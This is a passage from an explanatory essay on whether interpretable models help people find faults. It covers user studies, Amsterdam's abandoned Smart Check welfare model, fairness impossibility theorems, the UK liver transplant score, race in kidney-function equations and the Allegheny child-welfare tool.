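| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high, closer to the US average | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Nobody guessed the model's prediction, and half the people saw a warning about unusual flats | Worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

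The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved half the distance. People who saw the two-variable model with its weights visible moved about as far as people who saw the eight-variable black box. Labelling the black box "Human Expert" made no clear difference either.

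### Why seeing the weights made people worse

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. One is information overload, in which the numbers on the screen distract people from the flat's odd layout. The other is anchoring, in which people's later estimates shift towards a number they have already seen.

In the first two experiments, people could still see their own guess of the model's prediction when they estimated the price. Those who knew the weights had guessed the prediction well, so the number they saw was too high. People with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower, which probably helped them estimate the price.

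The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and people who saw the weights still did worse, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation. The gap essentially disappeared when people were warned that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

This result is consistent with information overload but does not establish it. A message pointing out the problem would probably help anyone who had missed it, whatever the reason. Some people may have trusted the formula because it looked sensible. In the first experiment, people who saw the two weights were slightly more confident in the model than people with the eight-variable black box, though the second experiment found no difference. The fourth experiment also used only the two-variable model, and two weights are not much to take in. The first two experiments provide better evidence for overload, because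 people who saw all eight weights did worst both at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices.

The researchers suggest warning users automatically about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate before they see the model, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. All three seem sensible for a caseworker or doctor who handles one case at a time. But the participants were laypeople who received a flat fee regardless of accuracy, and they used a simple linear model. A professional accountable for mistakes might check more carefully.

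The researchers themselves found a fault by reading the model. They saw from its weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and used this to design the trap flats. They say this would have been harder with a black box. They were looking for a weakness in the whole model, while the participants were trying to price one flat after another.

### Doctors and other users

Experts have not clearly done better at catching wrong outputs. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested concept bottleneck models, which are neural networks that first predict named concepts and then base their decisions on them. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each judged ten images of skin conditions, of which the model got seven right. They could see concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", change any that looked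 wrong, and watch the model's diagnosis update. In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a similar model.

The concepts brought people into closer agreement with the models but did not make people significantly more accurate. Changing the concepts often increased people's trust, which was sometimes misplaced. Some of the blackjack players had a deliberately worse model, which received 65% of all the changes, so they may have noticed that something was wrong with it. But only 23 of the 52 players who could change a concept did, and only seven of the twelve clinicians did.

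Post-hoc explanations have a similar record. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with an AI model's predictions. Adding a saliency map raised this to 88.5%, but the improvement was not statistically significant. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) combined many such studies and found that people do better with an AI model that comes with explanations, but that the explanations are not the main reason. This evidence applies only indirectly to interpretable models, whose explanations are at least accurate.

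### Searching a whole model for faults

People can learn to read the curves of an additive model fairly quickly. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports a small study in which 25 people, ranging from no experience to expert, answered 83% of the warm-up questions about such a model correctly. Spotting a wrong curve is harder, because the reader also has to know what the curve should look like.

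Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested this with an EBM that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. They deliberately trained it on too little data, which made some of its curves implausible, such as one that predicted more rentals in high winds. The 42 participants knew the model was imperfect. They studied its curves and practised on 16 cases, learning the true answer each time. The model got half of these cases badly wrong.

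On new cases, the participants' average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. They correctly answered 48% of the questions about how the model behaves, compared with 20% for guessing. When they chose which of several ranges of a variable contained a large error, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Half of them could also ask a chatbot about the model, which made no significant difference.

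So people found only about one in three of the faults, even though the right answer was in front of them. It is also unclear how much the curves helped. Anyone who has cycled in strong wind could correct the wind prediction without seeing a curve, and people had seen in the practice cases where the model failed. Kruschel and colleagues plan to add a group that uses a black-box model, which should make this clearer.

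Professional data scientists miss faults too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), planted errors in a dataset about income and gave eleven data scientists a model trained on it. Six had an interpretable additive model, and five had a black box with SHAP explanations. The researchers then asked about the variables that contained the errors. These totals combine both groups:

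| Planted error | Data scientists who found it |
|---|---|
| Age set to 38, the average, for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Education included twice, as two separate variables | 3 of 11 |
| Federal employees listed under three different names | 1 of 11 |

The age error made predicted income spike at exactly 38. Seven of the eleven missed the error, even though the question was about age and income. On a more general question, ten recognised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work well now. Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists and found that many trusted the tools too much. Respondents leaned towards putting a model into use even when they saw nonsensical explanations, although the more experienced ones were less inclined to.

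Some of this skill can probably be taught. Caruana warns readers to be suspicious of jumps at round numbers, which almost always come from human habits or policies. But general expertise in machine learning may not be enough. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists SHAP explanations, then asked them ten questions about the data and the model. The novices scored 81% and the experts 74%, a gap that could easily be chance in such small groups. The researchers attribute it to novices going through every plot while experts skimmed. But the experts were more cautious about relying on the explanations, and that caution matters more for finding faults than remembering what a plot showed.

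Knowledge of the subject may matter even more. Like the pneumonia researchers, the power engineers who helped correct Rudin's New York models knew the subject and were looking for mistakes, and the team could change the model to fix any they found. In an AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin says her first attempt used a black box and recommended repairs that made no sense.

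The experiments therefore show only that readability helps people predict a model's output. The best evidence that people can find a wrong pattern in the whole model is still cases like these two, which don't show how often this happens, or how much more often than with a black box.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct pattern. The eight-variable flat-price model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, which looks like an error but accounted for the overlap between total rooms and bedrooms. In *No, this is not how it's supposed to be* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), Kevin Bauer and colleagues describe a planned trial in which about 200 professional developers would build models of German flat prices with or without SHAP explanations. The trial would test whether developers who see explanations throw out accurate models that conflict with their expectations.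 If they do, some of the apparent faults that people remove from readable models may be correct patterns.

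## Why did Amsterdam's open, interpretable welfare model fail?

Amsterdam ran into several faults with Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications. These faults did not show in the model's curves, so even a careful reader could not have found them. Staff could read the model, the city listed it in a public register and gave its code to journalists, and the team tested it for bias before using it on real applicants. The city still abandoned it in November 2023, after a pilot lasting a few months.

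### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and can send it to the investigations department. Investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

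The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over caseworkers' initial review of welfare applications. It wanted to conduct fewer investigations, find errors in a higher share of them, and reduce the bias its caseworkers showed. An internal document projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the aim was to protect applicants from the debt of having to repay excess benefits, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. Officials also wanted to avoid repeating the childcare benefits scandal, in which the national government had used an algorithm and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

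Smart Check is an EBM with 15 input variables, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid variables such as postcodes that might stand in for them. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

The model could not reject anyone. *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Algorithm Register (a public list of government algorithms), describes three human steps after the model flagged an application. One employee checked whether the application really deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

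### Outside advice and open files

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the plan. But the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates, did not approve the plan, which the city presented to it in late 2021.

In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, also records objections that treating year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory and that the city was using algorithms on its residents without democratic control. The team removed age and several other variables but carried on. The elected city council learned of the project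 only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked Amsterdam for the welfare model's code, data and documents. It had fought for more than a year to get such material elsewhere. Amsterdam handed it over immediately, except for individual applicants' records, which European data protection law prevented the city from sharing. As Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains, the journalists instead wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned the totals.

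This arrangement protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's totals, though they saw no sign that anyone had altered them. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, city staff could not recreate the original split between training and test data. Their new figures for the corrected model also differed from the published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions were substantively the same, but even an outsider with all the released files could not have reproduced the analysis exactly.

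### The first model and the correction

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients, so the model learned from people whom officials had already chosen to investigate. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. The model learned to predict this label, which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation.

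In 2022 the team ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the false positive share, the percentage of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It wanted to spread needless investigations equally across groups.

The model failed that test. It wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality at a rate about 30% higher than the rate for Dutch nationals. The rate was almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for people with a Western one, and 14% higher for men than for women.

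Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, points out that a model trained on past investigations can inherit historic biases. But when the city ran its bias test on caseworkers, it found roughly the opposite of the model's pattern. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, so the model had not simply copied the errors they were making on applications. The model's bias may have come from how officials had chosen or labelled the older cases, but nobody has established this.

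The team then reweighted the training data, which means making some cases count for more than others. Suppose the data has 100 people with a Western nationality, 50 of them labelled investigation worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled. The team could make both groups count as if 55 had the label:

| Case | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation worthy | 50 | 1.10 | 55 |
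| Western, not worthy | 50 | 0.90 | 45 |
| Non-Western, investigation worthy | 60 | 0.92 | 55 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 40 | 1.13 | 45 |

In the weighted data, nationality does not predict the label, so a model trained on that data is less likely to rely on variables that differ between nationality groups.

The correction worked on the city's test data. People with Western and non-Western nationalities now had almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The bias against men remained because the team had not tried to remove it. The model had also already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than everyone else, and Lighthouse Reports later found that the correction had widened this gap. A city spokesperson said that the bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

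Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes. Each further division leaves fewer people in each group, which makes bias harder to detect.

### The pilot of 2023

In the pilot, the team ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The Algorithm Register dates the pilot from April to July 2023, openresearch.amsterdam from April to August, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August. An April start is most likely because both of the city's own records give it.

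According to Lighthouse Reports, the model's bias reversed, and it now wrongly flagged women at a rate 22% higher than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but the number rose. The investigations it prompted were hardly more likely to uncover a problem than those started by caseworkers.

The makeup of the training data could explain the rise. In training data where half the cases are worth investigating, a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that a case is one of them. If only 7% of cases are worth investigating, and nothing else differs, the same evidence gives a chance of about 9%. The threshold would have to be about 0.94 for a flagged applicant to have at least a 56% chance of needing an investigation. This calculation is rough because the 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, not the true share of problem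 applications, but it supports the journalists' view that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. One possibility is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and those it is later used on. The team had chosen weights to cancel a pattern in old investigations. If that pattern was weaker among the people who applied in 2023, the same weights would overcorrect. This is a guess, since Lighthouse Reports could not say what caused the change.

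Chance may also have played a part. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the women's rate would be 22% higher. A gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. According to openresearch.amsterdam's summary, the city's own evaluation found the bias analysis inconclusive. It also found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, which contradicts the journalists' account.

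The two sides may have used different comparisons. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center article, which Lighthouse helped to report, says a person reviewed each application alongside the model. If the model did replace the screening, any claim that it did better or worse than caseworkers depends on figures from an earlier period.

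Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. Serious doubt was therefore enough for the city to stop, even without proof of discrimination, which is a sensible standard for a model that can send investigators to people's homes.

### Different measures, different victims

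Whether the first model was biased, and against whom, depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports published enough figures to work out what happened to 10,000 applicants from each group:

| Per 10,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 3,536 | 2,088 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,768 | 1,370 |
| **All flagged** | **5,304** | **3,458** |

The false positive rate, the percentage of people with nothing to investigate whom the model flags, was 43.88% for non-Dutch applicants. That was 1,768 people, so 1,768 / 0.4388 = 4,029 non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. The other 5,971 applications were investigation worthy, so the base rate (the share of a group that has the label) was about 60%. The same calculation for Dutch applicants gives 1,370 / 0.2586 = 5,298 people with nothing to investigate, and a base rate of about 47%. Both base rates are far above the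 7% of people that caseworkers flagged in practice, so these cases were not typical of the city's welfare population.

| Measure | What it compares | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flags, out of everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags, out of everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags, out of people with nothing to investigate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
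| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, out of all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False negative rate | Missed cases, out of those worth investigating | 40.8% | 55.6% |

The model was less fair to Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. But non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, which made the model much less fair to them by the false positive rate. The city rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on efficiency. An applicant facing an unnecessary home visit would probably agree, but someone who thinks a score should mean the same thing for everyone might not.

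The city's own measure also has a weakness. Suppose a model wrongly flagged exactly 15% of all applicants in each group. With these base rates, it would flag 37% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 28% of the Dutch ones. Non-Dutch people whose applications were in order would still face a higher risk of a needless investigation, even though the groups would be equal on the city's measure.

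These comparisons also depend on who applies. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that a group's false positive rate can fall even if the model treats every existing member the same as before. If another 2,000 non-Dutch people had sent in faultless applications and the model had flagged none of them, the rate would have dropped from 44% to 29%. A change in bias between the test and the pilot could therefore partly reflect a change in the applicants.

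### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Lighthouse Reports argues that such conflicts between measures are mathematically guaranteed, referring to a result that several researchers found at about the same time while studying the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica had pointed to unequal error rates, and the company behind COMPAS replied that a high score was equally reliable for black and white defendants.

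Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the result from one equation, which holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and p is the base rate. PPV is the share of flags that are correct, so it equals one minus the false discovery rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, the right-hand side differs between them, so FPR must differ too.

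Smart Check's figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose the model had been as reliable for Dutch applicants as for the others, with two-thirds of its flags correct and 59.2% of the applications worth investigating caught. It would have caught about 2,785 of the 4,702 Dutch applications worth investigating. It would also have wrongly flagged about 1,392 of the 5,298 with nothing to investigate, or 26%. The rate of wrongful flags for non-Dutch applicants would still be 44%, and the difference in base rates would account for the entire gap.

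If base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no model that gets some cases right can have the same false discovery rate, false positive rate and false negative rate in both groups. Any two of the three can still be equal in principle. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar theorem for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their first condition is that a score of, say, 0.6 means a 60% chance of having the predicted property in each group. The other two are that people who have the property get the same average score in both groups, and that people who lack it do too. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can nearly hold only if one of those is nearly true. The theorem also covers human decisions.

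*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example of giving up one of the three fairness criteria. Two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and a given score means the same probability in both. With a threshold of 0.50, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and makes the false negative rates nearly equal too. But by Chouldechova's equation, only about 54% of the flags in that group would then be correct, compared with 73% in the other. Officials would also have to treat people with the same score differently because of their group.

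The theorem does not rule out Amsterdam's goal of equal false positive shares, which is not one of its three conditions. A model could flag 40% of each group and be wrong about 35% of those flags, giving both groups a false positive share of 14% despite their different base rates. This model would pass the city's test, but it would still be unfair to people with nothing to investigate, because it would wrongly flag about 35% of them in one group and 26% in the other.

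The theorem shows only that certain gaps cannot all be zero at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates it by saying that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. A more accurate model could narrow several of the gaps, and a perfect one would have none. In Amsterdam the correction did widen the gap in false discovery rates, but the theorem cannot explain why the model missed the city's target in the pilot, or why the bias changed direction.

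The base rates are also uncertain. Chouldechova cautions that COMPAS studies count only people who were caught reoffending, so comparisons between groups may mislead if police catch members of one group more often. If officials searched non-Dutch people's files more thoroughly, the 60% and 47% figures would partly reflect that extra scrutiny. Better mathematics cannot correct this, because all these measures are calculated as if the labels were correct.

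### What the curves could not show

Reading Smart Check could have revealed some kinds of faults. If the score had jumped at an arbitrary amount of savings, someone could have asked why. The Participation Council needed only the list of variables to object to the use of year of birth. The journalists invented a welfare applicant and used the released model to score that person. A black box's score would have been harder to explain.

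The faults that mattered most were harder to see:

| Fault | Could readers see it in the model? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Using age as a risk factor | Yes, from the list of variables | Objections from the people affected |
| Variables that indirectly disadvantage a nationality | Only as a suspicion | Testing the results by nationality |
| Subjective labels | No | Having several officials label the same cases |
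| A threshold suited to the wrong base rate | No | Comparing the training data with ordinary applications |
| Bias that changes between test and use | No | Monitoring the model in use |
| A contested choice of fairness measure | No | Public debate |

Leaving nationality out of the model made bias by nationality harder to see in the model. A curve for the number of addresses shows how much each extra address adds to the score, but a reader would need data on the applicants to find out which of them have many addresses. Including nationality as an input would have made its effect visible, but the model would then have openly scored people by nationality.

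Readers also had less knowledge to check the model against than the pneumonia researchers, who knew enough about asthma to see that their model had its effect backwards. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how strongly a second address should predict a faulty welfare application, so a wrong curve could still look reasonable.

In the published accounts, testing exposed the biases by nationality, sex and parenthood. Some of these tests would have worked on a black box too, since they need only the model's outputs and information about the applicants. Using an EBM made the model easier to explain but did little to show whether it was fair.

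### What people learned from it

One reading is that the safeguards worked. The city tried the model on a limited scale, found that it might discriminate, and stopped. Groot Wassink told the council he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. On this view, Smart Check was a reasonable experiment with a disappointing result. De Koning wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve it.

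Openness was only part of the reason the project ended. The warning came mainly from the city's own bias tests, and the journalists published their full analysis in 2025, after the project had ended. De Zwart had recommended ending it in early November 2023, but he was an adviser with access, not a member of the public who had read the register. The evidence led to a decision because an alderman had to answer to elected councillors. The released files later let outsiders confirm the city's account, discover the bias against parents and challenge the choice of measure.

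De Zwart draws the opposite lesson, telling the reporters that the city had used every tool of responsible AI on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". He mainly objected that the city had not shown it needed the model, and that it is illegitimate to judge people by predictions from other people's past behaviour. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said its members had distrusted the model from the start. A better pilot would not have satisfied them, since they objected to the model's purpose and intrusiveness as well as its errors.

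Other organisations disagree about whether governments should use risk profiling at all. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that checks government algorithms, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. Amnesty International called in June 2026 for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, and asked public bodies to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026).

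Some evidence suggests that welfare recipients elsewhere share the council's distrust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between slow decisions by officials and faster decisions by AI with more wrongful rejections. Welfare recipients were less willing than others to accept the AI, and the others overestimated recipients' willingness even when paid to guess correctly. Telling people about a right of appeal raised trust only slightly. The surveys suggest that a city cannot judge whether recipients will accept AI by asking the general public, but they are only indirect evidence about Smart Check because they concerned decisions to award benefits rather than flags for investigation.

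Another objection is the cost, which the city estimated at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

Stopping the model did not remove bias from the system, however. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, and its own test had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with biases of its own. The city promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions but has postponed it several times. If bias justified stopping Smart Check, it also justifies publishing that report and correcting the caseworkers' process.

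De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model could still overlook some groups and would still process personal data. But a wrong flag could mean an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation, so the city could tolerate more mistakes while it learned whether the model worked.

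## Why have published formulas kept serious faults for years?

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check within months because its own tests suggested bias and an alderman was accountable for the result. Other published formulas have kept serious faults for much longer. The UK uses one to choose who gets a donated liver, American laboratories used another to estimate how well patients' kidneys work, and a county in Pennsylvania adopted a third to score reports of child neglect. All three are regressions, which are much easier to check than neural networks.

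### How the UK's liver score works

NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the UK, introduced the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) in March 2018. Until then, each region had ranked its patients by the severity of their disease. Now, when a suitable liver becomes available, a computer scores the patients on a national list and the one with the highest score gets the first offer. The score is

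TBS = expected survival with the transplant − expected survival without it

The algorithm used to allocate livers for transplant in the UK takes in seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient, according to *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to The Lancet by Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023).

Both survival predictions count only the next five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, explain why this matters. A young patient may gain decades from a transplant, but the score ignores every year after the fifth. In this invented example, the limit reverses the order of two patients:

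| Patient | Life expectancy without a transplant | Life expectancy with one | Full gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 years | 33 years | 30 years | 2 years |
| Aged 65 | 1 year | 13 years | 12 years | 4 years |

Scores modelled from the records of patients at Edinburgh's transplant unit follow the same pattern. These are the medians for two age groups whose liver disease was equally severe:

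| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with one, up to five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| TBS | 706 | 1,317 |

The older group's score is nearly twice as high, almost entirely because of the difference in predicted survival without a transplant. About 85% of patients live at least five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with a transplant is close to four and a half years for nearly everyone. Narayanan and colleagues point out that a score meant to weigh need against benefit therefore mostly measures need.

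That may be reasonable to measure. Older patients may well die sooner than younger ones with equally severe disease, although biases in the waiting-list data could exaggerate the difference. But NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists two aims for the scheme: more years of life from each liver and fewer deaths on the waiting list. A five-year limit suits the second aim much better than the first.

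### The warning about age

A patient group pointed this out through official channels in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It warned that a five-year limit would underestimate the benefit to younger people, who would also have to compete directly with all other adults. The developers had chosen five years because they lacked data for longer periods. Narayanan and colleagues note that even when the developers discussed the limit in a 2024 paper, they did not mention its effect on younger patients.

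The effect showed up as a wider gap in waiting times between younger and older patients. Personnel Today reports that before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By August 2023 the gap was 156 days, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it had to make difficult decisions and that the system was saving lives.

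Some evidence supports that reply. The developers' evaluation, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years, with no harm to survival after transplants. The longer record is less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Afterwards, the share ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, and the scheme also replaced regional lists with a national one, so the formula may explain only part of any change.

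Counting deaths also misses much of the harm of a long wait. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, one patient describes waiting more than three years and becoming too ill to work by the second year. The organisations want the score to account for quality of life.

In November 2023 the Financial Times reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, had found out about the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and health officials repeatedly told her she would not understand it. She used an online calculator, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team, to work out how the score treated younger patients. Doctors could not override the score, and patients could not appeal.

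### Cancer that appeared to lengthen life

Another fault in the score affected patients with liver cancer. Attia and colleagues, who include Harrison, added cancer to the records of simulated patients with chronic liver disease. This made the patients less likely to get an offer, because the formula predicted that cancer would help them survive without a transplant. By the letter's measure, a small tumour roughly doubled predicted survival.

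In the score's first three years of use, excluding its suspension during the pandemic, cancer patients rarely received livers. Their risk of dying on the waiting list or being removed because they had deteriorated was 58% higher than that of patients with liver disease alone.

The pneumonia researchers could see the asthma fault in a single weight. The TBS has no single weight for cancer, because it uses separate regression models, built from different data sources, for patients with and without it. Each model can look sensible alone, and the fault appears only when someone runs the same patient through both. Narayanan and colleagues think this is why it went unnoticed for so long. They call the TBS "more of a black box" than its predecessor, but also say that its regression models are interpretable. Both descriptions are fair, since a person can read each equation but cannot easily predict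 how 28 variables and two sets of equations will rank hundreds of patients.

Some doctors defended the lower priority. According to a reply in The Lancet, cited in a reader's comment below the article, young cancer patients often have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant if the cancer returns. That could justify making some cancer patients wait, but it would not make it plausible that the same patient would live longer with a tumour than without one.

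NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022, five months before the letter appeared, so the letter explained the fault publicly but did not prompt the correction. Narayanan and colleagues say NHS Blood and Transplant made the update because so few cancer patients were getting livers. In April 2025 the patient organisations were still asking whether the change had worked.

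### The liver score's present status

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the whole scheme in 2025. The charity PSC Support responded to a draft of the review in *NLOS*. It supported the draft's proposals to stop using age as an unadjusted variable and to score patients on a broader measure of need. The draft also recommended an appeals process and a calculator that patients could use. The charity was "deeply concerned" that changes to the scheme agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect.

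The review was complete by December 2025, according to Manas (2025) in *Medical Director Bulletin*. Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the letter to The Lancet, and Lisa Mumford are to lead the changes. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's website still named the TBS as the scoring system, more than eight years after its introduction and 11 years after the patient group's warning.

### Race in the kidney equations

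Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is roughly how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring GFR directly requires injecting a tracer and timing how fast the body clears it. Laboratories usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail.

In 1999 Andrew Levey and colleagues published an equation for estimating glomerular filtration rate (GFR), based on 1,628 patients in a study of diet and kidney disease. Black participants had a higher measured GFR on average than others with the same creatinine, age and sex, so the equation multiplied their estimates by a fixed number. The researchers suggested that the difference arose because Black people have more muscle on average. The multiplier was 1.21 in the short version that many laboratories adopted, and 1.159 in a successor published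 in 2009.

For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation is:

estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

Suppose a 50-year-old man has a creatinine of 3.6. In the United States, adults can generally start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated GFR is 20 or lower.

| Equation | Estimated GFR | Can he start to build up waiting time? |
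|---|---|---|
| 2009, if he is not Black | 18.6 | Yes |
| 2009, if he is Black | 21.5 | No |
| 2021, whatever his race | 19.7 | Yes |

Under the 2009 equation, a Black man of that age would have to wait until his creatinine reached about 3.8, by which time his kidneys would be working less well.

The multiplier was easy to see because it was printed in the equation and many laboratory reports gave two results, one of them for Black patients. Critics objected that race is a poor substitute for muscle mass, and that doctors often assigned it by looking at the patient. PBS's *How Algorithms Decide Who Gets a Kidney* makes the general point that using race in clinical algorithms can worsen inequality. A few hospitals began dropping the multiplier in 2017, often after medical students campaigned against it. In 2020 two American kidney organisations set up a joint task force, which recommended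 a new equation without race in September 2021.

Deleting the multiplier from the old equation would have caused a different error. When Lesley Inker and colleagues tested the equations in 2021, the 2009 version overestimated Black participants' GFR by a median of 3.7 units. Without its multiplier, it underestimated their GFR by 7.1. The new equation underestimated Black participants' GFR by 3.6 and overestimated everyone else's by 3.9. The task force accepted some error for both groups to stop treating patients differently by race. It also encouraged wider use of cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle and makes the estimate more accurate when combined with creatinine.

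The American transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022. In January 2023 it told hospitals to find Black patients whom the old equations had delayed and to restore their lost waiting time. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,000 people had gained an average of about two years.

### The Allegheny child-welfare score

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports possible neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. The tool searches county records on the family, including earlier reports, time in jail and mental-health treatment, and produces a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means a greater predicted chance that the county will remove the child from home within two years. For the highest scores, the county investigates unless a supervisor decides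 otherwise.

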